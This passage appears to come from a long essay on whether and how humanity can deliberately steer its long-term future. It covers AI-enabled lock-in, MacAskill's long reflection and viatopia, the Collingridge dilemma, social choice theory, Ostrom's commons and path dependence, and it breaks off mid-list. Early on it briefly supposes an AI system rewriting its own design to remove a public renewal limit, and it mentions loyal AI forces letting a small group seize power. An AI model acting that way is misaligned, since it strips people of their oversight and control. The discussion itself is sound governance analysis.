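Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can let a coup succeed. An army and police force of loyal AI systems would remove this check, so a very small group could make a choice that bound everyone else. Such a group has a much weaker claim to bind later generations than a large majority does, and even a large majority might have no right to do so.

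MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, even if no small group takes control. A world dictator might reflect at length or give up power, so a dictatorship would not settle everything immediately. But MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they would have nobody to challenge their views.

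*Liberalism Forever* (2026) recommends adapting existing liberal institutions to future challenges rather than building radical new ones. Elections and divided powers give many people a say and make mistakes easier to correct. However, these institutions work partly because governments need the cooperation of the people they govern, so the institutions would have to be adapted before AI made that cooperation unnecessary.

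People could also limit the AI systems that hold power, for example by designing them to stop working after a fixed period unless the public renewed them. Founders who wanted permanence would leave out such a limit, and a system able to rewrite its own design might remove it. People might also have little time to set limits. On MacAskill's account, a regime could pass the point of no return well before it had the means to last for ever, because it would only have to stay in power until it acquired them.

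## The view that we should choose a process and leave the outcome open

If people can soon make choices that last for millions of years, their mistakes could last as long. Some writers conclude that humanity should for now choose arrangements under which people can notice and correct errors, and leave the long-run outcome to later generations, who will probably know more. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to where they can see the land.

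Choosing a process takes less foresight than choosing an outcome, because people only have to know which arrangements would help whatever direction civilisation takes. Writers have applied this idea on very different scales, from a single reform to a million years of debate.

### Piecemeal reform

Popper's doubts about forecasting led him to reject plans to remake a whole society. According to an encyclopedia entry on *piecemeal social engineering*, he thought reason could justify only small, step-by-step changes that people kept revising as they learned from experience.

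A city that wants fewer road deaths might lower the speed limit in one district, count the accidents for a year, and then extend the lower limit or remove it. If it changed the speed limit, the road layout and the driving test everywhere at once, and deaths rose, nobody could tell which change had caused the rise.

The method works when results appear soon and people can undo what they did. Unlike a speed limit, a decision about who owns the stars may meet neither condition. MacAskill adds that advanced AI may bring many huge problems at once, and that the rule of fixing the most urgent one first gives no way to rank them. People might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser first. A follower of Popper could answer that a grand vision is no better for ranking problems if it depends on forecasts nobody can make.

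### The Collingridge dilemma

Trial and error is hard to apply to technology, because by the time people see an error, it may be too expensive to correct. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

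Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the effects of leaded petrol or exhaust fumes on whole cities. People now know these effects well, but cars have become very hard to change.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, so he tried to make late correction easier. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he associated with hard-to-correct technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

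Flexibility usually costs more. Suppose a region expects to need as much electricity as ten small power stations produce. One large station could supply it for $10 billion. Ten small ones would cost $1.2 billion each, or $12 billion in all, but if demand turned out to be low, the region could stop after three, having spent $3.6 billion. If the probability of low demand is p, the small stations cost 12 − 8.4p billion dollars on average, which is less than $10 billion only if p is above about 24 percent.

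Croy's main objection is that this kind of calculation requires a forecast, and Collingridge thought reliable forecasts were impossible at the stage when they would be most useful. People who knew nothing about p would have no more reason to build small stations than large ones. Croy concludes that people should always develop some correctable options, but should not always prefer them.

People may also fail to notice a mistake. Collingridge described energy planners who build extra capacity in case demand grows. Consumers then respond by using more energy, so the forecast of higher demand looks correct.

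Experience with new technologies since 1980 has been better than the dilemma would suggest. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, may emit pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators tend to act late, but they often catch up. In the United States, tighter controls cut estimated deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Nuclear power, which Collingridge thought was the clearest example of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people, partly because engineers could build several layers of protection into a small number of plants.

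The article counts late regulation as a success only where natural systems can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Tens of thousands of people died from coal pollution while regulators were catching up, but the survivors could still learn from that mistake, which would be impossible after one that killed everyone.

### Differential technology development

Where late correction would not work, people can try to have protection ready before the danger arrives. Bostrom proposed this in 2002. *Differential technology development* (2022) develops it into the principle that governments and others who fund or regulate research should delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include defences against a dangerous technology, features that make it safer, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Low-emission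 energy is one such substitute. It suggests that the principle can help even when applied late, since people had burned fossil fuels on a huge scale long before they seriously tried to replace them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of technologies could matter. Suppose that in 10 years many people will be able to engineer a deadly virus, and that in 20 years buildings everywhere will have equipment that stops such viruses from spreading. If the risk of a catastrophic release is 2 percent a year in between, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If research funding brings the equipment forward by 4 years and controls on laboratory supplies delay the virus by 3, the gap shrinks from 10 years to 3 and the total risk falls to about 6 percent. Both technologies still arrive, so these measures are compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture.

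People can use the principle only if they can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the proposal, concludes that both are "sometimes viable". Foresight may be hardest for research that could be used either to protect people or to harm them. Studying how a virus spreads between people, for instance, could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon.

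### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord apply the idea to civilisation as a whole. In Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, humanity first gets through the dangerous period that began in 1945 and makes the risk of destroying itself very low. It then spends a long time working out what is valuable, a stage he and MacAskill call the long reflection. It waits until afterwards to do things it cannot undo, such as settling the stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals that the reflection might take anywhere from centuries to millions of years.

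*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints long passages from interviews in which MacAskill gives his reasons. He argues that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making moral mistakes that are just as serious. He calls it reckless to simply tell AI systems to work out what is right and do it. AI could supply arguments and new experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first.

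He also thinks we would lose little by delaying. Life on Earth has perhaps half a billion to a billion years left, so even a million years would take up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of that time, and a much smaller share of the time available in space.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that there is an answer to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who believed that some genuine values cannot all be realised together. No society, for example, could fully have both the broad political participation of Athens and the discipline of Sparta. The philosophers taking part in a long reflection would also be products of their time. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, they might defend whatever their own society depended on. In partial reply to the first point, MacAskill suggests that different parts of civilisation could pursue different values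 if some disagreements prove impossible to resolve.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. The name means roughly "by way of this place". He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, whose past visions of an ideal society usually look terrible to later generations, and with Popper's piecemeal approach, which gives society no overall direction.

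MacAskill describes viatopia using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, low levels of catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. He presents the list as provisional.

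Nearly everyone could support most of this, but it is not neutral. Wealth and technology help a society reach terrible goals as well as good ones. Croy's objection to Collingridge also applies to the aim of keeping many futures possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number of options is practically infinite, so people can only try to keep the desirable ones. To do that, they need some idea of what is desirable before they start reflecting.

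MacAskill's list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so people would have to judge correctly which rules deserve that protection.

### What waiting is worth

The case for delay depends on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose people must choose between two irreversible plans. One would lead to a future worth 100 units and the other to a future worth nothing, and at present each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing now is therefore worth 50 units on average. If people reflect first, they will have an 80 percent chance of picking the good plan. But there is a probability q that they will lose the choice while they wait, because of a disaster or a rival, and end up with nothing. Waiting is then worth

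80 × (1 − q).

If q is 20 percent, waiting is worth 64 units and people should wait. If q is 50 percent, waiting is worth 40 units and they should choose now, even though they would know more later. Waiting and choosing now are equally good when q is 37.5 percent. If the people who live through the delay would also give up benefits worth 10 units, this threshold falls to 25 percent.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long reflection. Ignoring any losses from delay, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would reach the 37.5 percent limit after about 470 years. A reflection of 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 21,000, and one of a million years only if it were below about 1 in 2 million. This is a good reason to put safety first, but it also means that a long reflection would require a very safe world.

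Some people argue for preventing extinction because it lets our descendants decide later whether spreading through space would do more harm than good. Lukas Gloor thinks they exaggerate this "option value". He argues that if careful and compassionate people are in charge by then, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong by accident and such people never get to decide. He still gives option value some weight, but his point implies that people who worry about these outcomes should try to prevent them now.

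### Rivals during the wait

Competition would continue even if most people agreed to reflect first. Stocker argues that whoever first broke the agreement and began settling the galaxy might gain more than by waiting. Everyone would know this, so nobody would expect the reflection to last, which would make breaking the agreement even more tempting.

This reasoning assumes that people could break the agreement without consequences. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that if rival countries agreed to slow AI down, each would probably discover if the other cheated and could respond in kind, which makes cooperation easier. That reply works less well for space, where a single launch might be enough and nobody could call the spacecraft back.

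The people living through the reflection might also lose patience. Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up their own interests for descendants more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, argues that if scientists learned to stop ageing, a government could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 until philosophers had spent millennia discussing whether that was wise.

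### Power to keep the future open

Stocker also objects to the order of the stages. To end the risk of nuclear war, people might need a world government or one country with all the weapons, but whether to create either is the kind of question the long reflection is supposed to consider. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence so that people can reflect better. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that if greater safety always means some loss of openness, it may make little sense to divide the future into one stage for safety and another for reflection.

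Hanson thinks the plan would amount to global control strong enough to deserve the name "world government". Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can change society so much that the change would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

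One reply in the forum discussion is that a long reflection could allow most changes, even those that would be very hard to reverse, and forbid only those that nobody could ever reverse. This would need far less control. Another participant answers that if difficulty does not matter, it is hard to say what is irreversible apart from extinction. Forbidding only extinction would not stop people from settling the stars or redesigning their own minds, but also forbidding changes that are very hard to reverse would bring back the control that Hanson fears.

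Others reply that even a static world might be better than extinction or a future in which ruthless competition has eliminated everything people value. They may be right, but they are then defending the long reflection as the lesser evil and no longer claiming that it would keep the future open.

### Short, renewable commitments

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people could agree to a short period of reflection and then decide whether to extend it. They could begin this way without a world government or a plan for thousands of years. For example, the country leading in AI might invite every other country to a convention that would have one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. MacAskill describes this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, in which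 each short period gives people the means to arrange a longer one.

With short periods, people can stop once further reflection is no longer worth the risk. In the earlier example, suppose the first century of reflection raises the chance of picking the good plan from 50 to 70 percent, the second raises it only to 75 percent, and later centuries add nothing. If each century carries a 10 percent risk of losing the choice, the first is worthwhile because it raises the overall chance of getting the good plan from 50 to 63 percent (0.9 × 70). Continuing for a second century would then lower that chance from 70 to 67.5 percent (0.9 × 75), so people should stop after the first.

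The idea of temporary agreements has precedents. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and replaced them with definitive ones nine years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

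Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, noted that the comparison with lock-in is imperfect, because a ruler who wants power will use each term to secure the next, while people who reflect for a month may decide that a month was enough. He also pointed out that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could gradually lead to lock-in. An expiry date prevents this only if people can still refuse to renew the constitution when it expires, and a government that no longer needed their work or obedience could ignore their refusal.

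## The view that humanity is not an agent that can choose

If a convention of countries wrote a constitution for the world after AGI, the delegates would have chosen it, but it is less clear that humanity would have. Huxley compared humanity to a managing director, who has a mind with which to make decisions. If humanity has no such mind, then what people call humanity choosing its future would be some smaller group choosing for everyone else. This raises a doubt about whether humanity can choose at all, and a moral objection to anyone choosing on its behalf.

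### What makes a group an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments and churches can be agents in their own right. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their test, which requires an agent to have representations of the world (such as beliefs), motivations (such as desires) and the capacity to act on the two together. A company can pass this test, for example, when its accounts show that sales are falling, its owners have agreed that it should make a profit, and its board can respond by closing a factory.

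Humanity has some shared beliefs, some shared goals and some capacity to act on them. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, so they have something close to a shared picture of the climate. All 193 members of the UN adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, but the 17 goals are not ranked, so they give little guidance when two of them conflict. The capacity to act is the weakest of the three. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but any of five countries can veto them.

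Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, uses a different test, taken from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A group is an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together as a whole, even if they do not yet fit. Humanity has no such commitment, but Collins thinks it still has abilities. A pianist and a flautist who have never met are able to play a duet. Over many years, thousands of walkers can clear a path through a forest that none of them could have cleared alone. Similarly, humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable and is probably able to limit global warming.

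Collins does not think humanity can decide to do these things. She argues that a group without the commitment cannot make decisions, and that only something that can make decisions can have obligations. Her forest path resembles the spread of farming, which resulted from people's deliberate actions although nobody chose the outcome. Her argument is therefore consistent with people together bringing about a better future, but it does not support the idea that humanity would have chosen it. Humanity could still become an agent, since on her account a group becomes one once the commitment exists.

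Bill Wringe disagrees with her about obligations. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, he accepts that an obligation must be addressed to some agent, but denies that this agent must be the one who bears it. Everyone together could then have a duty that we address to individual people. This dispute matters less for steering the future than for blame, because on both accounts it is people and organisations who would have to act.

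### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose three blocs of equal size try to form a single view on whether to ban a new technology. They all accept that the world should ban it if and only if it is dangerous and a ban is enforceable.

| | Is it dangerous? | Is a ban enforceable? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
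| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for a ban and a majority rejects the ban, which is known as the discursive dilemma. If the blocs vote only on the reasons and draw the conclusion from them, they get a ban that two of the three oppose. If they vote only on the ban, they reject it but cannot give a reason that most of them share.

List and Pettit proved that when propositions are linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members equally, settle each proposition by the same rule from members' views on that proposition alone, and always produce a complete and consistent result. Organisations cope by relaxing one of these conditions. A committee that notices the contradiction can return to the question of danger, or let its view of the reasons override its vote on the ban. Humanity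 as a whole has no body responsible for noticing such contradictions.

Preferences can conflict in a similar way. Suppose the blocs must choose between staying on Earth, settling space now, and reflecting for centuries before deciding.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Stay | Settle | Reflect |
| Bloc B | Settle | Reflect | Stay |
| Bloc C | Reflect | Stay | Settle |

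Bloc A might put reflection last because it fears the global control that Hanson thinks a long reflection would need. Two of the three blocs prefer staying to settling, two prefer settling to reflecting, and two prefer reflecting to staying. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the blocs vote between two futures and then between the winner and the third, the future held back until the second vote always wins. A chairperson who wanted humanity to settle space could get that result by holding the first vote between staying and reflecting.

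### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a collective ranking whatever rankings people have.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
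- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preference between any two options always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting on pairs of options meets the last three but fails the first, because in a cycle it produces no ranking.

Arrow's result means that no such rule works for every possible set of rankings. People's actual rankings may still produce a clear answer. For example, three blocs cannot produce a cycle if the futures can be ordered from the most cautious to the boldest and each bloc likes a future less the further it is from its favourite in either direction.

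The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose the blocs score each future out of 10. Bloc A gives staying 10, settling 1 and reflecting 0. Bloc B gives settling 10, reflecting 9 and staying 0. Bloc C gives reflecting 10, staying 5 and settling 0. The rankings are the same as before, but reflecting now wins with 19 points, against 15 for staying and 11 for settling. However, nobody knows how to check whether a point means as much to one bloc as to another, and each bloc has a reason to exaggerate.

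The theorem applies equally to a committee of three, and committees make decisions every day, so it cannot show that humanity is unable to choose. It does undermine the idea that humanity has a single will that the right voting system would reveal, because reasonable systems can produce different results from the same opinions.

### How far people's values differ

These problems matter less the more people agree. In a 2024 study, the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether national values have been growing more alike. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey, which has questioned new samples of people in many countries since 1981. Their data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they measured how much the countries' average answers varied.

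The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 percent for euthanasia. In each country's first survey, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did. Much of the divergence came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania becoming more tolerant while averages in Asia and Africa hardly moved. Countries close to each other became more alike.

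This divergence is evidence against the view that trade and contact are enough to produce moral convergence. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after long reflection, which no country has tried. The divergence has also slowed, with no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s among 33 countries with data for three decades. The questions that divided countries most were about sex, family and death, and people who disagree about a topic like divorce may still agree about engineered viruses.

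People agree more about aims for AI than about who should pursue them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though it was not statistically significant in China.

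People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

Differences in general values may also be a poor guide to disagreements about AI. In the preprint *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, similarly found only moderate differences between countries in support for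 military AI.

None of these surveys asked people what they wanted the world to be like in a thousand years. Almost any future a person hopes for could be their reason for preferring safe AI to fast progress.

### Who would be choosing for whom

C. S. Lewis thought that even if humanity could act as one, the result would be some people ruling others. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception, for instance, gives the living power over who will exist. He imagined a last stage in which a few planners, whom he called Conditioners, could give their descendants any conscience they liked. The planners would have set aside the morality they inherited, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

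His argument is strong against designing the minds of later generations but much weaker against eradicating smallpox, which left them freer than they would have been. Every generation shapes the next, even through neglect, so a generation that refuses to steer still has power over the unborn. The more important difference between choices is how much of the result later generations will be able to undo.

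Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that no planning office could collect in time all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it is known only to people on the spot. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users everywhere use less, though few of them know why. Hayek had also argued, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that a central plan needs an agreed ranking of everyone's aims, and that because no such ranking exists, the planners impose their own.

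But people not yet born cannot bid for tin, so prices reflect their interests only if someone alive today expects to profit by serving them. Hayek also supported some common action, including general rules and even an international federation that could stop states from harming each other but could not direct their economies. His argument is much stronger against planning the future in detail than against ruling out a few disasters.

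Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp asked who is speaking when scholars talk about humanity's interests. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argued that a small, unrepresentative community had shaped the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) around its own vision of a technologically advanced future. They wanted many more people to help decide which risks to run. Lundgren and Tallberg provide some evidence that this could change the decision. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

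In 1795, Immanuel Kant rejected world government, which might seem the obvious way to give everyone a say. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, leaving a soulless despotism that would finally collapse into anarchy. Bostrom, by contrast, warned that an oppressive singleton might be permanent, because its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no foreign government could put pressure on it.

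It is also unclear what would make such a government legitimate. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people. If seats were allocated by population instead, India and China would have over a third of them. There is also no existing power that most people would trust to govern the world. Regulating AI is a far smaller task, and according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do it effectively, against 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

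To stop any state from building a forbidden weapon, a world federation would have to be stronger than every state. Supporters can reply that it would have narrow powers and elected officials, but once it was that strong, only its own institutions would keep it within its limits.

### Choosing without a single chooser

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D pointed out that steering does not require a single agent that wants one thing. Assadi builds a similar idea into his definition of an evolutionary future. He counts a course as chosen if, before it begins, it lies in the "bargaining range" of the dominant actors, which roughly means that each would prefer it to no agreement.

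This makes a chosen future easier to achieve by changing who chooses. A deal between two great powers would count as a choice even if nobody else had a say. Such a deal would prevent a future that no powerful actor wanted, but would leave Cremer and Kemp's question unanswered.

Parties can also agree on what to avoid while disagreeing about what to aim for. If the three blocs add human extinction to their list of futures and all rank it last, the cycle among the other three futures remains, but every bloc prefers any of those three to extinction. Some fears about AI are similarly widespread. In a poll by the research firm Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, many respondents were anxious about AI taking control, although the results also suggested a growing gap between countries.

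The agreement may not last, because all three blocs can dread extinction and still disagree about how much to give up for a slightly lower chance of it. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations*, report surveys from Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in which most people said they cared about future generations. Many said they would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them. Yet many did not support policies to reduce global warming or their country's national debt if those policies would leave people alive today somewhat worse off. They may have doubted that the policies would work, or distrusted the governments that would carry them out.

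Bargaining can sometimes serve several different aims at once. Suppose one bloc cares nine times as much about what happens on Earth as about what happens in space, and another has the opposite priorities. If they share control of both equally, each gets half of what it wants. If the first takes Earth and the second takes space, each gets 90 percent. They don't have to agree about which matters more. But the terms of a bargain depend on what each side could do without it, so people with little to offer or threaten may get very little.

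### From a fishery to the world

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had managed a shared resource without a ruler or private owners. One case in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked in small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a system by trial and error.

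Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the fishing locations, spaced so that no net blocked fish from reaching the next. The fishers drew lots for starting places. From September to January each moved one place east every day, and from January to May one place west, so everyone had a turn at the best spots as the fish migrated. Enforcement took little effort, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was.

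The Alanya fishery had no ruler, but it had ties to the state. National law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements, and the fishers filed their list with the mayor and the police. Ostrom also studied failures, including the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where larger and more varied groups competed for the fish.

The main obstacles to doing something similar for the whole world are the ways states differ from the fishers at Alanya. The fishers were alike, met constantly and could see each other's nets, whereas states differ enormously in power and can hide what happens in a laboratory. Many governments also do not represent the people they rule, so an agreement among all states would not be an agreement among billions of people. The number of parties is a smaller obstacle. There are about 200 states, only twice as many as there were fishers, and states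 have negotiated treaties on several technologies. Ostrom also found that large systems often work in layers, with small groups running their own affairs inside bigger ones.

The fishers could also experiment for ten years, because a bad rule lost them only part of a season's catch. In a 1999 article on whether such lessons apply globally, Ostrom and her colleagues pointed out that people have only one globe to experiment with.

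The unborn are harder still to include. Each fisher at Alanya gave up a good spot one day and got one later, and could retaliate against a cheat. Future generations can offer nothing in return and cannot punish anyone. Some governments have appointed people to speak for future generations, as Wales did under a 2015 law, but a commissioner has to guess what those generations would want. People who steer the future may also influence what later people want. If they design their successors to be content, as MacAskill imagines a dictator doing, the successors' approval would not be evidence that their designers had chosen well.

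## How much history has depended on accidents and decisions

If competition or convergence sets the course of civilisation, most past accidents and decisions should have stopped mattering after a few centuries, but some should still be shaping the world if early choices can become fixed. Nobody can rerun history with one event changed. However, mathematicians can describe processes in which small events have large effects, and researchers have found or created a few cases in which something like history happened several times.

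### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. If the first ball is red, the urn now holds two reds and one black, so the next ball is more likely to be red. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

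The share of red balls therefore settles down, but nobody could have predicted where. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that it is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Three draws show why. The chance of drawing red, red and then black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders have the same chance, so the chance of drawing exactly two reds is 1/4. The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. By symmetry, no reds and one red each have a chance of 1/4. After n draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of reds has a chance of 1/(n + 1).

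Early draws have a lasting influence. Red starts with a 50 percent chance of ending up in the majority. That chance rises to 75 percent if the first ball drawn is red, and to about 94 percent if the first three are red.

A small change in the rule removes this influence. Suppose drawing a red ball adds two reds and one black, and drawing a black ball adds three reds and two blacks. The share of black balls then settles at about 37 percent, even if the urn begins with a million reds and one black. People who think history is highly contingent liken it to the first urn, and those who think different choices lead to the same outcome liken it to the second.

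We can't tell from one run which of them is right. Mailler points out that we could produce exactly the same pattern of draws without any feedback, by picking a secret number at random and adding a red ball each time with that probability. An observer who saw one urn settle at 80 percent red would have to start the same urn again to find out whether early accidents had produced that figure or it had been fixed in advance.

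### Arthur's competing technologies

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied this kind of process to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, gives an example in which half the buyers would at first get 10 units of benefit from A and 8 from B, while the other half would get 8 from A and 10 from B. For every ten people who adopt a technology, its value to later adopters rises by 1 unit.

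At first, buyers choose whichever of two technologies, A or B, suits them. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B do better with A, so nobody chooses B again. If each new buyer is equally likely to be of either type, one technology will gain such a lead after 441 buyers on average (21²). Which one does so depends only on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

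Feedback can also work against the leading technology. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. Such a technology becomes less attractive as it gains a lead, so the market shares end up the same whatever order adopters arrive in. Arthur defines "small events" as those that an observer's model leaves out, such as a dog running into the road while drivers on an island are settling which side to drive on. Contingency in this sense does not require real randomness, because an observer who knew everything could have predicted the result.

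An outcome can also be bad without being contingent. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 units at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A because it is always better for the next person, although B would have been worth far more after ninety adoptions. No accident is involved, so people would make the same mistake every time.

### The QWERTY dispute

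David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, offered the keyboard as a real case. Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter partly to stop its typebars from jamming. By the early 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and new designs were removing the jamming problem. One rival, the Ideal keyboard, had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, was first taught on QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could also change their keyboards more cheaply than typists could retrain. David argues that by the mid-1890s the industry had settled on "the wrong system".

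David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong layout came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. These seemed to show that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they described the flaws in the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75 percent faster, while eighteen who had extra training on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid much of that group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

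Earle Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard for the US government in the 1950s, in a study that the web page *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes as properly controlled. Typists retraining from QWERTY needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed, and Strong recommended against switching. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found that Dvorak's advantage was 2 to 6 percent at most, while the design researcher Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. QWERTY is therefore probably a little worse than the best alternative, but not by enough to justify retraining.

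Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. They show that Sholes placed letters on neighbouring typebars only if they rarely occur together in English. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, neighbouring typebars would have struck one after the other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that Sholes chose well for his machine, but it does not explain why people use the same layout on phones, which have no typebars. Today's layout is still a result of history, though that history involved more skill and less luck than David suggested.

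Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: history determined the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other.
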